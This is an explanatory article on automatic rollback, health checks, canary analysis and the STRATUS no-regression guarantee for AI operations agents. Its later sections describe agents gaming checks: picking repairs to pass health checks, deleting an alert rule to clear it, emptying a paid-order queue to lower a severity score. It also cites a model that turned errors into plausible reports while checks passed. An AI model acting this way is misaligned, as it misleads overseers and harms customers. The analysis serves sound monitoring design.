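# Automatic rollback after failed health checks, and the harms such checks miss

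## How automatic rollback works

Automatic rollback is a procedure for changing computer services while people are using them. Software records the system's current state, then makes the change, which may be a new version of a program or a new value for a setting. It then runs automatic tests, called health checks, on the live service to determine whether the system is working well enough to keep the change. If the checks fail, the software restores the recorded state.

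Automatic rollback is attractive because it is fast. Clare Liguori, a principal engineer at Amazon's cloud business AWS, said in a 2021 interview quoted by the developer-tools company Graphite that when a release causes trouble, the release system is usually already reversing it by the time the engineer on call logs in. The same procedure suits operations agents, AI systems that diagnose and repair live computer services by issuing commands, because it can limit the damage from a wrong command. It does so only if a health check fails, and a health check covers only what somebody set it up to measure.

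### The loop, step by step

In an invented but ordinary case, a shop runs two services, checkout and invoicing, on one database that accepts 200 connections at a time. Checkout runs as ten identical copies, each limited to 10 connections, so it can hold up to 100. Invoicing can hold up to 80. During a busy hour, customers' requests to checkout start to time out while waiting for a free connection, which triggers an alert. An operations agent responds by deciding to raise checkout's limit from 10 to 20 connections per copy.

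Before changing anything, the loop records the state it may have to restore. Here it records only the old limit of 10, and not invoicing's settings or its queue of unsent invoices, since the planned action does not touch them.

After the agent acts, checkout immediately takes the 20 spare connections, then takes each slot that opens up when invoicing closes an old connection.

The loop then waits through an observation window, the time after an action during which health checks can still trigger a rollback. The window might last five minutes, because some faults take minutes or hours to appear. During that time, the number of timeouts falls, but the database is now full and refuses new connections from invoicing.

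The health checks run during the window or at its end. In this case they cover checkout's timeouts and the alert that started the job, and both look fine.

So the loop commits, meaning it keeps the change and is no longer set to reverse it, even though invoicing is still cut off. If a check had failed, the loop would have restored the value of 10, checkout would have released its extra connections, and both services would have returned to their previous state, including the timeouts. Invoices that customers should have received in the meantime would still need compensation, a new action to offset an effect that nobody can reverse.

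Engineers call the harm to invoicing collateral damage, meaning harm to something the action was not meant to change. If invoicing has its own alert, someone will learn of the problem soon, but too late for the rollback loop to act on it. Without such an alert, this is a silent failure, which produces no error, alert or failed check.

### What the checks read

The simplest health check tests whether a process is running. Kubernetes, open-source software that runs services across many machines, calls its version a liveness probe. It runs programs in containers, which it groups into units called Pods, and a program on each machine probes the containers. By default, according to Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*, a probe runs every 10 seconds, waits one second for an answer and counts the container as failed after three failures in a row. Kubernetes then restarts the container.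 If the probe sends a web request, any status code from 200 to 399 counts as a success, whatever the rest of the response contains. If it only tries to connect to a network port, an open port is enough, even when the program closes the connection immediately.

A readiness probe uses the same mechanisms to decide whether a Pod should receive traffic. It can also test whether each back-end service the program needs is available. Suppose invoicing's readiness probe tries to open a database connection. In the shop's case, the probe would correctly detect that invoicing can't connect, but Kubernetes would respond by taking invoicing's Pods out of service, which wouldn't change checkout's limit. A liveness probe with the same test would be worse, because Kubernetes would keep restarting invoicing for a fault that lies elsewhere.

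After a repair, an obvious check is whether the alert that prompted the agent to start work has cleared. An alert is a rule that a monitoring system evaluates repeatedly, such as "more than 1% of checkout requests timed out in the last five minutes", and it clears when the rule no longer holds. A rule about checkout timeouts doesn't detect problems with invoicing, however, and the alert can also clear because customers have stopped reaching checkout at all.

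A test request goes through the service as a customer's would. For example, software places a dummy order and examines the response. The test proves more if it checks that the price on the order is correct than if it only confirms that a response came back. Either way, it covers only the one path that the request follows.

Checks on error rate and delay measure real traffic instead. Flagger, an open-source tool that automates releases on Kubernetes, has one of each built in. The example settings in its *Metrics Analysis* page require at least 99% of responses to carry no server-error code (500 or above) and 99% of requests to finish within 500 milliseconds. The first rule counts a "page not found" response (code 404) as a success, but a custom check on the same page limits those responses to 5%. A response that gives the wrong price for an order passes all of these checks if it arrives promptly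 with code 200.

The last kind of check needs a canary, a small part of a service that receives a change first, for comparison with the unchanged part. AWS's *Gradual deployments in Amazon ECS with linear and canary strategies* describes a version for Amazon ECS, AWS's service for running containers, that sends a small percentage of traffic to the new version and monitors it before shifting the rest. The check compares the same metrics on both sides. If the whole internet is slow that afternoon, both sides are slow and the difference stays near zero, whereas a fixed limit on delay could not allow for the slowdown. The next section covers how many requests the comparison needs. More requests would not fix the problem of the shop's database, which the canary and the unchanged part share. If the change overloads the database, both sides are affected equally and the comparison shows no difference.

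### Detecting a failed release and reversing it

Kubernetes can detect a failed release, but it does not reverse it automatically. It manages a service through an object called a Deployment, which lists the program version to run and the number of copies. When the version changes, Kubernetes gradually replaces old copies with new ones, by default keeping no more than a quarter of them unavailable at any time. Kubernetes' *Deployments* gives the example of a mistyped version number. Kubernetes starts one new copy, cannot fetch the non-existent version, and stops there, while the three old copies keep serving customers. A person then has to type the command that undoes the release.

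By default, Kubernetes marks a release as stalled after 600 seconds without progress. According to the current Kubernetes documentation, it then "takes no action on a stalled Deployment other than to report" the condition, though it keeps retrying the release. The decision to roll back is left to "higher level orchestrators", meaning other tools that read the report.

Kubernetes also defines a stalled release narrowly. The deadline stops applying once all the new copies are available, and by default a copy counts as available as soon as its readiness probe passes. The release then stays marked as successful even if copies fail later. Plain Kubernetes therefore has an observation window of zero seconds after the first successful readiness check, unless somebody sets a longer one.

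Flagger supplies the missing half. As Flagger's *How it works* sets out, it keeps a second Deployment, the primary, which runs the last good version and normally receives all the traffic. When somebody changes the original Deployment, Flagger treats the changed version as a canary. Flagger's *Deployment Strategies* lists the steps that follow, here with the page's example settings:

1. Flagger confirms that the Pods are healthy, runs any test that the owners have attached, and sends 2% of traffic to the canary.
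2. Every minute it checks the canary's success rate and delay. If they are within limits, the canary's share grows by another 2%.
3. If a check fails, the share stops growing and a counter of failed checks goes up by one.
4. If the counter reaches 10, Flagger sends all traffic back to the primary, shuts the canary down and marks the release as failed.
5. If the share reaches 50%, Flagger copies the new version over the primary, and the release is complete.

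A commit takes at least the interval between checks multiplied by the number of steps, 1 minute × (50 ÷ 2), or 25 minutes. Once checks start failing continuously, a rollback takes the interval multiplied by the failure limit, 1 minute × 10, or 10 minutes. A version that is broken from the start therefore serves 2% of requests for about ten minutes, while one that breaks only under heavier load may serve nearly half of them for as long. A version can also fail nine checks and still be committed. To roll back, Flagger only has to redirect traffic, because the old version never stopped running.

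Flagger watches settings files as well as program versions, so the shop's new connection limit could go through the same steps. It would probably pass, because the canary tests the new limit on only one copy. At that stage the database needs at most 100 connections for the old copies of checkout, 20 for the canary and 80 for invoicing, which makes exactly 200, so invoicing keeps its connections. When Flagger promotes the change to all ten copies, the possible demand rises to 280 and invoicing loses its connections. The remaining steps include a check on the health of the Pods, but they don't measure error rates or delay again.

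### Choices that decide what the loop catches

With Flagger, whoever writes a service's release file sets the thresholds, and this is normally the people who run the service. The people who run checkout know what is normal for it but have less reason to think about invoicing. Flagger can run custom queries against a monitoring system, so checkout's release file could include a limit on invoicing's failed connections, but only if someone has thought of the link between the two services.

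The length of the wait is a compromise. On Amazon ECS, the observation window is called bake time. It starts when all copies of the new version are healthy and the old version is down to 0%, and AWS gives the default as less than five minutes. That is long enough to catch a crash, but a fault that appears with the nightly batch job needs a window of many hours. During that time the team cannot safely release anything else, and an unrelated disturbance has more time to set off a rollback. Emergencies call for a shorter wait, and an operations agent works in them more often than a release system does. For urgent changes, Flagger has a setting that skips the analysis altogether.

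Rollback software can restore only what it has saved. Kubernetes keeps ten old versions of a Deployment by default, and if that number is set to zero, it cannot undo a release. An undo restores only the Pod template, the part of the Deployment that describes the program and its settings, and not the number of copies. If checkout's limit is in the template, an undo restores it to 10, but if the agent changed the limit in a separate settings file, it stays at 20. Flagger avoids this gap by keeping its own copy of such files for the primary. Neither tool has a record of a command that the agent typed directly into the database. A service's first release also has no earlier version to restore. AWS's *Amazon ECS deployment failure detection* describes a system that can detect a failed release and reverse it, but only if an earlier release ran to completion.

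Designers have made opposite choices about how to treat missing data. Kubernetes counts a check as successful if the container has no probe of that kind, and if a probe can't produce a verdict, Kubernetes takes no action and tries again. According to AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring*, automatic rollback on SageMaker, AWS's service for hosting machine-learning models, does not work during a release if nobody has set up alarms. In both cases the change stands, and nobody is told that the protection is missing. Flagger can instead treat missing data as a failure, which can block a good release. One user, yashp24 (2024), in *Halt advancement no values found for kuma metric request-success-rate*, described releases of a demonstration program that Flagger kept halting because its query for the success rate returned no values; the canary ended as failed. This is a single report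 without a diagnosis, but nothing in it points to a fault in the program.

### Four results of a check

A check can pass or fail, and the action's outcome can be acceptable or bad, so there are four combinations. The table illustrates each one using the shop's connection limit.

| | Outcome acceptable | Outcome bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Check passes** | Correct pass: the database has room to spare, checkout recovers and invoicing carries on | False pass: checkout recovers and invoicing loses its connections |
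| **Check fails** | False alarm: the new limit works, but an outage at a card company raises checkout's error rate during the window | Correct alarm: the extra connections exhaust the database's memory and checkout's error rate rises |

A false alarm wastes time and brings the original problem back, but engineers notice it because they want to know why a rollback happened. A false pass looks identical to a correct pass in the loop's logs, so engineers need a record from outside the check, such as invoicing's logs or a customer complaint, to tell them apart. A team can therefore learn something about its alarms by counting rollbacks, but almost nothing about its false passes.

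Tighter thresholds usually catch more bad changes but also reverse more good ones, as when the limit is 99.9% successful responses instead of 99%. They help only with harms that some metric registers. No threshold on checkout's timeouts would turn the false pass in the table into an alarm, because the timeouts actually fell.

### Fixed scripts and operations agents

Automatic repair is older than AI agents, and much of it consists of fixed scripts. A script might delete temporary files whenever a disk is 90% full. Because its author chose the action in advance, they could also choose a check and an undo step for it and test all three together.

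An operations agent chooses its action when a problem occurs. If checkout is timing out, the agent might raise the limit, restart the service, add copies or kill a long-running database query. Killing a query leaves no old value to restore. Whoever set up the health checks did not know which action the agent would choose, so the checks are either general ones, such as error rates, or the alert that started the job.

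The agent also often decides when the work is finished. A script ends at its last line, and Flagger stops when a counter or a traffic share reaches a number set by a person. An agent may stop because the alert has cleared and it judges the problem solved, which amounts to a commit. If it wrongly assumed that only checkout used the database, that assumption shaped both its action and its choice of evidence that the action worked. Engineers can keep the agent from choosing the evidence by having separate software control the window, the checks and the commit. In the shop's case, that software would still have committed the change if it had checked only checkout.

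## What a passed health check can show

A passed check means that the metrics it covers stayed within their limits for the requests received during the observation window. This was true in the shop's case, but invoicing still lost its connections. A bad change can pass because no metric records the harm, or because the harm is too rare to stand out among the requests served. It can also pass because the harm begins after the window closes, affects someone whose experience isn't monitored, or comes from code that no request ran during the check. These causes need different remedies. For instance, more requests make a rare fault visible, but they don't reveal a harm that no metric records.

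### Harm that no metric records

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guide to running services, estimates the harm from a bad release by the share of requests that fail. A footnote says the estimate leaves out incidents such as data leaks. A version of checkout that showed customers each other's addresses or the wrong prices would pass checks on error rate and delay.

A hypothetical example shows how much a health check can miss when some harms don't affect the metrics it reads. Suppose a team makes 10,000 changes and 5% of them are bad. Of the bad changes, 60% affect a metric that the check reads. The check catches 95% of those and raises a false alarm on 2% of the good changes.

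| | Changes | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 9,500 | 9,310 | 190 |
| Bad, visible in a metric | 300 | 15 | 285 |
| Bad, invisible | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,525 | 475 |

Of the 9,525 changes that pass, 215 are bad, or about 2.3%. The check has therefore more than halved the share of bad changes, but it has also reversed 190 good ones. Catching all 300 visible faults would lower the share only slightly, to about 2.1% (200 of 9,510). Making more faults visible would help more. If 80% of bad changes affected a metric and the check still caught 95% of those, the share would fall to about 1.3%.

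The team cannot calculate the 60% from the loop's own logs, because false passes look the same as correct ones there. The formal guarantee in the next section has the same limit. It proves that a repair never worsens a severity score (a single number that sums up how unhealthy a system appears), so it covers only the harms included in that score.

### Harm too rare for the sample

Suppose a canary, which runs the new version of a service, and a control, which runs the unchanged version, each serve 10,000 requests. If a fault in the new version doubles the error rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the control will have 10 errors on average and the canary 20.

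Both counts vary by chance. For rare, independent errors, the variance of a count is about equal to its average, so the difference between the counts has a variance of about 10 + 20 = 30 and a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5 errors. A two-sided 5% test, which wrongly flags 5% of harmless changes, fails the canary only if the counts differ in either direction by more than 1.96 × √30, or about 10.7 errors. The average difference is 10, slightly below that threshold, so the test catches the fault only about 45% of the time. A test that checks only for increases catches it about 57% of the time.

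With 100,000 requests on each side, the average difference grows to 100 errors, while the standard deviation grows only to about 17. The threshold is then about 34 errors, and the test nearly always detects the fault.

Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, gives the general formula for the number of requests needed on each side:

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth catching, and σ² is the variance of a single request's result, about 0.0015 in this case. z₁ sets the false-alarm rate (1.96 for a two-sided 5% test), and z₂ sets the chance of catching the fault (0.84 for 80%). Catching the rise from 0.1% to 0.2% with 80% probability requires about 23,500 requests on each side. Catching a rise to only 0.15% requires about 78,000 on each side.

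Few canaries get that much traffic quickly. If a service receives 100 requests a second and sends 2% of them to the canary, as in Flagger's example settings, the canary needs more than three hours to receive 23,500 requests. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) reports that Google's internal service for judging canaries requires at least five minutes of data in practice. In five minutes, this canary would receive 600 requests. Flagger's example limit of 99% successful responses would not catch the fault at any sample size, because a version with 0.2% errors responds successfully 99.8% of the time.

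The comparison also needs separate figures for the canary. In an example from Google, a canary that receives 5% of traffic fails 20% of its requests. The error rate for the whole service rises by only one percentage point, which engineers could mistake for noise.

A pass in these tests means only that they found no significant harm. A team can instead require evidence that any harm is small. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music service Spotify uses both kinds of test. A deterioration test assumes that the metric did not get worse, and fails the change only on strong evidence that it did. A non-inferiority test assumes that the metric got worse by at least a set margin, and passes the change only if the data rule that out.

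The choice between a deterioration test and a non-inferiority test matters most when data are scarce. Suppose the shop sets the margin at 0.1 percentage points, the size of the fault above. With 10,000 requests on each side, a deterioration test at the 5% level passes the faulty version about 43% of the time, compared with about 5% for a non-inferiority test at the same level. The non-inferiority test would also block roughly 30% of versions that are no worse than the old one. With 100,000 requests on each side, it would block almost none of them.

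A sample with no bad events is also weaker evidence than it appears. If each request has a probability p of causing a bad event, the chance of seeing none in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 requests without a wrong charge, the shop can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.03%. At 0.03%, a billion requests would produce 300,000 wrong charges.

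Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to such research, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the trial followed, and for how long. Likewise, if nobody compares charges with prices, the shop can't learn anything about the rate of wrong charges from having recorded none, however many requests it has served. The rule also gives only an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that treating that limit as the frequency can make unobserved side effects appear more common than they are.

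### Harm that begins after the window

A memory leak is the standard example of a harm that health checks miss. If each copy of checkout loses 10 megabytes a minute and has 2,000 to spare, it runs out after 200 minutes. Over a five-minute window, the loss is only 50 megabytes, which looks like ordinary variation.

Light load can also delay the appearance of a fault. Google notes that performance faults usually appear only under heavy load, so a release may pass its canary at a quiet hour and then fail the next morning. For services that process long jobs, such as video encoding, Google recommends in the same chapter that the canary last at least as long as one job.

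A health check can pass after harm has begun if its metric lags behind the harm. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) describes this delay in computer networks, where other machines keep acting on a link's old state until they update their records. A health check has the same problem if it reads an average over the past hour. Five minutes after a change, 55 minutes of that average still describe the old version. Google advises using metrics that cover no more time than the canary does.

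### Harm that the monitoring does not see

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) studies incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud in which a fault affected users while monitoring reported a healthy system. In its model, an app is anything that uses a system, whether a person, a program or another system. An observer inside the system gathers information about its health, and a reactor repairs the system when the observer reports a problem. A gray failure occurs when at least one app finds the system unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy. Huang and colleagues call this gap differential observability.

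The simplest example is a heartbeat, a signal that a program sends at intervals to show that it is running. If the part of the program that handles requests gets stuck while the part that sends heartbeats keeps working, the check passes even though customers get no answers. Slow hardware can also go undetected. According to Borrill, a fast connection between a computer's components can fall back to a speed 12.8 times lower without reporting any error. A check that tests only whether the connection is up will still pass.

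In one Azure case, virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) lost much of their network access, for example because of a faulty driver. The monitoring software still received their heartbeats because these travelled through a local channel on the same physical machine, not over the external network. Nothing triggered a repair until a customer complained.

In another case, a bug hid the fact that a storage server was almost full, so the software that assigned data kept sending it more. The server crashed, and the restart meant to repair it made it look healthy again without fixing the problem, so it received more data and crashed again. Eventually the system removed the server, which put more pressure on the remaining servers until they failed in the same way.

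In the shop's case, the database is the system, invoicing is an app and the checks on checkout are the observer. This is a gray failure because invoicing's connections failed. The term "false pass" is broader because it also covers harm that nobody notices. For example, if a new version overcharges customers by a cent and none of them spots it, no app finds the system unhealthy, but the outcome is still bad.

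Redundancy can increase the number of users affected by a partial failure. A large network may have several central switches, so that traffic can go around one that stops working. But a switch that drops a few messages at random still appears to be working, so its neighbours keep sending traffic through it. Suppose a web page needs answers from m servers, and each answer passes through one of n switches chosen at random. The probability that at least one answer passes through a particular switch is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ᵐ. With 4 switches and 20 answers, that is 99.7%, so a single bad switch can delay almost every page.

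An average can hide harm even when the monitoring covers every user. Suppose a change to a video service makes films start 20 milliseconds sooner for 95% of viewers and 380 milliseconds later for the other 5%. The average start time stays the same. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) raise this problem at Netflix in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*. They argue that longer start times matter most to viewers with slow connections, who already had long waits and are more likely to cancel. Their test compares the whole distribution of start times between canary and control, so it can detect a rise in the longest waits even when the averages are the same.

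The canary may also harm the control group. In an example from Google, the canary's answer to one request changes what a customer's device sends next, and the unchanged version receives that second request. Any resulting errors count against the control, which makes the canary look better. Google therefore recommends checking the whole service's health against fixed limits, as well as comparing the two groups.

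Huang and colleagues do not expect anyone to close the gap completely. A cloud provider cannot track how every customer uses its machines, and customers' programs cannot inspect the provider's internal components. The provider can send test messages that imitate typical use, but too many of them add load to a system that may already be struggling. AI agents can also produce misleading evidence. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) uses the term "fail-plausible" for cases in which a language model turned an internal error into a believable report while the automatic checks kept passing.

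### Code that did not run

Suppose a new version of checkout fails on every refund, and one request in 5,000 is a refund. A canary that serves 600 requests has an 89% chance of receiving no refund requests. The first refund would expose the fault, but the check usually ends before the refund code runs.

Engineers can send artificial requests to test rarely used code. Google warns that such requests cover code better than they cover state, meaning the stored data and recent history that affect how the code behaves. A refund test on a new, empty account may pass while refunds on old accounts fail. Some tests are also unsafe to run on a live system. Artificial traffic to a billing service could charge real customers' cards, so a team may leave the billing code out of the check.

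Copying real requests to the new version and discarding its answers gives more realistic coverage, but the two versions may affect each other through anything they share. If both use the same cache, a store of recent results, each can reuse results the other has stored. The new version's response times then look better than they would if it ran alone.

### When the check becomes the target

An operations agent may choose its actions in order to pass the health check, which makes a pass weaker evidence than it would be for a change made for other reasons. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The best-known version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

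El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write this idea as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ is the difference between them. For the shop, G is how well the whole business runs after a repair and M is the health check's score. Choosing the repair with the highest M favours repairs with a high G, but also those with a high ξ, which look better than they are.

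The damage this does depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. If the discrepancy ξ follows a normal distribution, extreme values are rare enough that the measure M stays informative under all but very strong selection. If extreme values are more common, M can stop predicting the goal G among the top-scoring options, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, a higher M goes with a lower G, so further optimisation does harm. For such heavy-tailed discrepancies they suggest, as a rough guide, that a correlation of 0.99 between M and G justifies picking from the top 14% of options but nothing narrower, and that picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Most of their results assume that ξ is independent of G. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) removes that assumption.

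Judging by these figures, checks seem to select less strongly when they are used to reject changes than when they are used to choose the best one. In the earlier example the check passes 95% of changes, while an agent that simulates 100 repairs and keeps the one with the best score selects the top 1%.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, lists four mechanisms behind the law, which it takes from Manheim and Garrabrant. All four can occur in the shop:

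- **Regressional:** the measure matches the goal imperfectly. The repair with the best score may have had a quiet five minutes.
- **Extremal:** the usual relationship breaks down at extreme values. Fewer requests normally mean fewer timeouts and happier customers, but zero requests mean that nobody can reach the shop.
- **Causal:** an action changes the measure without affecting the goal. Deleting the alert rule clears the alert.
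- **Adversarial:** someone exploits the measure for their own ends. A supplier whose contract depends on the error rate might return code 200 with an empty page.

People can put the same pressure on a check without meaning to. The test in the sample-size example passes the faulty version 55% of the time. If a team treats each failure as a false alarm and retries, up to three attempts in all, the faulty version passes about 91% of the time. Google's canary service also learns what is normal for each program from past results. Davidovič and Beyer warn that if a user keeps retrying a dangerous release, the service eventually treats the dangerous behaviour as normal and stops flagging it.

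### The case for more metrics, and its cost

The obvious response to most of these problems is to measure more, as Huang and colleagues recommend. They compare a heartbeat check to a doctor who takes a patient's pulse but not their temperature or blood pressure. Google's canary service can check both the canary and a back end that receives requests from it. Recent tests of AI agents in site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping services running, also use wider checks. *SREGym* (2026) combines the success rate of users' requests with the state of the programs and machines behind them. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) requires that the original symptom not return after a repair, and separately counts actions outside the affected part of the system.

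Checking more metrics also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a loop tests m independent metrics, each with a false-alarm rate of α, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ. For eight metrics at 5% each, Schultzberg gives a figure of about 34%. In the example with 10,000 changes, rolling back on any such alarm would reverse about 3,200 of the 9,500 good changes. Real metrics often move together, which would usually lower the figure but not eliminate the problem. Google's canary service fails the whole evaluation if any single check fails, although it ignores failures that are typical of the program.

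The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of metrics. With eight metrics, each test has a permitted rate of 0.625% instead of 5%, which keeps the overall rate at or below 5%. The correction also makes real problems harder to detect. In the sample-size example, the chance of catching the doubled error rate falls from about 45% to about 18%, and the number of requests needed on each side for an 80% chance rises from about 23,500 to about 38,000.

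Schultzberg argues that companies often apply the correction for multiple comparisons too widely. In deciding whether to release a product change, he says, they need it only for the metrics they hope to improve, because every additional safety metric that must pass makes a release harder. But deciding whether to abort an experiment requires a correction across all metrics. Rolling back automatically when any metric looks bad is a decision of this second kind.

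A team can avoid the correction for multiple tests by committing a change only when it passes a non-inferiority test on every metric. Adding a metric then cannot make a false pass more likely, but it does make a harmless change less likely to pass. If each of ten independent tests has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, the change passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising the overall chance to about 80% requires a 98% chance on each test, which takes more requests.

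Repeated testing raises the false-alarm rate even with one metric. Lindon and colleagues found that Netflix developers ran tests several times during a canary to catch faults early, although the tests' stated error rate holds only for a single run. The researchers propose sequential tests, whose false-alarm rate stays fixed however often developers check the results. Developers can then stop a badly broken release within moments and still wait for enough data to judge a small fault.

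Google recommends choosing perhaps no more than a dozen metrics, based on how well they indicate problems that users would notice. Davidovič and Beyer likewise found that a few strong indicators usually worked much better than many weak ones. If a check raises too many false alarms, operators may ignore it or switch it off. Davidovič and Beyer report incidents in which people using the checks dismissed a correct failure result and released a broken version anyway.

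## A formal guarantee of no regression and its test

An operations agent that tries out repairs on a live system can make a failure worse. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025, NeurIPS) call this risk a main barrier to letting such agents run important systems, and they propose a rule to contain it. Their agent, also named STRATUS, groups its commands into transactions, sets of steps that either all take effect or all get reversed. It keeps a transaction only if the system's severity score is no higher afterwards than before. They call the resulting property Transactional No-Regression (TNR) and prove that, under three assumptions, an agent that follows the rule never leaves the system with a higher score than it had at the start.

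The proof is valid within its model, but how much the guarantee protects a real service depends on what the score counts and how closely the service fits the model's assumptions.

### The severity score and the commit rule

STRATUS divides its work among four agents built on language models. One detects failures, one diagnoses them, one issues repair commands and one undoes failed repairs. Only the repair and undo agents may change the system.

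The severity of a state s is a weighted sum:

µ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

A is the set of active alerts. V is the set of violated service-level agreements, which are promises to customers such as "we answer 99.9% of requests". L is the set of unhealthy machines, which represents lost capacity. The bars stand for the number of items in a set, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers. For example, with weights of 1, 3 and 2, a system with four alerts, one violated agreement and one unhealthy machine has a severity of 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. A completely unavailable system has infinite severity.

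Each transaction then follows three steps:

1. The repair agent records the current state.
2. It runs its commands one after another.
3. If the system has not crashed and µ(after) ≤ µ(before), the agent commits. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

An equal score is enough, so a transaction that improves nothing measurable still commits.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. First, only one agent at a time may change the system, and agents that only observe it do not affect its severity. Second, undo returns the system to exactly the recorded state. Third, no transaction contains more than K commands.

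Chen and colleagues set K to 20 after running several agents with limits of 3 to 30 steps per problem. When STRATUS used GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, its success rate rose from 0% with a limit of 3 steps to about 54% with a limit of 10. None of the agents improved much beyond 15 steps. The experiment did not measure how much damage a longer transaction can do.

### The proof

Let b be the severity when the detection agent first observes the failure. Under the theorem, severity is at most b in every state between transactions. Chen and colleagues prove this by induction, showing that it is true at the start and that no step can make it false.

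At the start, severity equals b. Now take any later state in which severity is at most b, and consider what can happen next:

- An agent reads information. This does not change the state, so severity stays the same.
- The repair agent commits a transaction. The rule allows this only if the new severity is no higher than the previous one, which was at most b.
- The undo agent reverses a transaction. Since undo is exact, the system is back in the previous state, where severity was at most b.

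Severity therefore never exceeds b. The limit K only restricts how many commands can run before the agent has to commit or undo, and this argument does not depend on it.

In one of the paper's examples, a repair fails after the agent shuts down every copy of a service, switches to a faulty program version and starts three copies. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30. Because 30 is more than 15, the undo agent restores the old state and severity returns to 15.

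Chen and colleagues describe the visible result of this attempt as 15 → 15, and the values 24 and 30 as hidden. Those values are hidden only from STRATUS's other agents. Customers are still using the service during the attempt, and in this example it has no running copies for part of that time. The theorem limits the severity that remains after a repair attempt, but not the severity during it.

The rule also calls for an undo after a complete crash. Exact undo must therefore work even when nothing else in the system does.

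### Harm that the theorem allows

Suppose the shop from the earlier sections puts paid orders in a queue, and a program takes them out for packing. The program slows down and 4,000 orders pile up. The backlog triggers an alert, which fires when more than 1,000 orders are waiting, and violates the shop's agreement to process every order within 30 minutes. With the weights used above, severity is 1 + 3 = 4.

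An operations agent now empties the queue. The alert clears because no orders are waiting, and the violation ends because no order in the queue is more than 30 minutes old. Severity falls to 0 and the agent commits, but the orders are gone, and 4,000 customers have paid for goods that nobody will pack.

This case can satisfy all three assumptions. Only one agent acted, and it used one command. If the loop copied the queue beforehand, it could have restored the queue exactly, but the fall in severity did not trigger a rollback, and the loop deleted the copy when it committed. The theorem holds, since 0 is less than 4, but the harm still occurs.

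STRATUS might refuse to empty the queue, because it rejects destructive commands that it cannot reverse. It also makes some of them reversible, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. But if it moved the orders to a backup queue, severity would still fall to 0 and the agent would still commit. The orders would then sit in the backup until somebody looked for them. To prevent this, the score would need a term that rises when orders disappear, such as the number of payments without a matching order.

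Adding up problems creates another gap, because fixing an old problem can offset a new one in the total. In the shop's other case, the agent raises checkout's connection limit and invoicing loses its connections. Suppose invoicing has its own alert and the score includes it. The change clears the alert for checkout's timeouts but triggers the one for invoicing's failed connections. Severity stays at 1, so the agent commits the change.

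Requiring severity to fall would block that exchange, but it would still allow a change that clears two minor alerts and triggers a serious one. The formula weights every alert equally, so "a disk is 80% full" counts as much as "customers can see each other's addresses".

The formula also ignores how bad each problem is. An alert that fires when more than 1% of requests time out adds the same amount to the score at 2% as at 60%. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes ongoing work on an extension to Meta's health checks that reports how far a metric exceeded its threshold and how widely, so that the release system can respond differently to a slight breach and a large failure.

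A stricter commit rule could prevent exchanges altogether. The agent would commit only if every alert, violation and unhealthy machine present after the transaction had also been present before it. The same induction proof would work, because if each transaction adds no problems, every problem that remains at the end was there at the start. However, the agent would roll back more often, since a single trivial new alert would reverse an otherwise good repair. The rule would still let the agent empty the queue, which triggers no new alert.

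### Changes that no agent makes

In the proof, the system changes only when an agent changes it. A live system also changes because traffic rises, disks fill up and hardware breaks. Severity can therefore exceed b even if every agent follows the rule.

The proof therefore doesn't cover any harm that begins after the commit. If a repair introduces the memory leak from the previous section, severity is lower right after the repair, so the agent commits. When checkout runs out of memory hours later, severity may rise well above b. The induction doesn't cover this rise because nobody issued a command then.

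Outside changes also distort the comparison of severity before and after a transaction. If traffic drops during a repair, severity may fall even though the repair did harm, and an unrelated outage can cause a false alarm. *SRE-Marathon* avoids this problem in its tests by comparing the damage in an agent's run with the damage in a second run with the same faults but no agent. Operators of a live service cannot replay the same hour without the agent. A canary gives them the closest equivalent to this comparison, but only for changes they can confine to a small part of the service.

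The one-writer assumption covers only STRATUS's own agents, which STRATUS prevents from making changes at the same time. Engineers, customers and Kubernetes itself continue to change the system, so an exact undo is undesirable. If the undo agent returned the whole shop to its state of ten minutes ago, it would erase every order placed since.

Chen and colleagues state that their implementation enforces all three assumptions, but they concede that perfect undo remains difficult in practice, particularly for an application's own data and for interactions with the outside world. They write that some operations may need compensation, which the proof does not cover. They also acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

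### How STRATUS undoes a repair

Each time the agent changes something, STRATUS adds an entry to a stack with the command, the type of object it affected and a saved state of that object. To undo a repair, STRATUS works backwards from the newest entry. In the paper's example, the agent deletes a Pod and then changes a Deployment twice. The undo agent reverses the second change, then the first, and then restores the Pod. The order matters because each saved state records the object at one point in the sequence.

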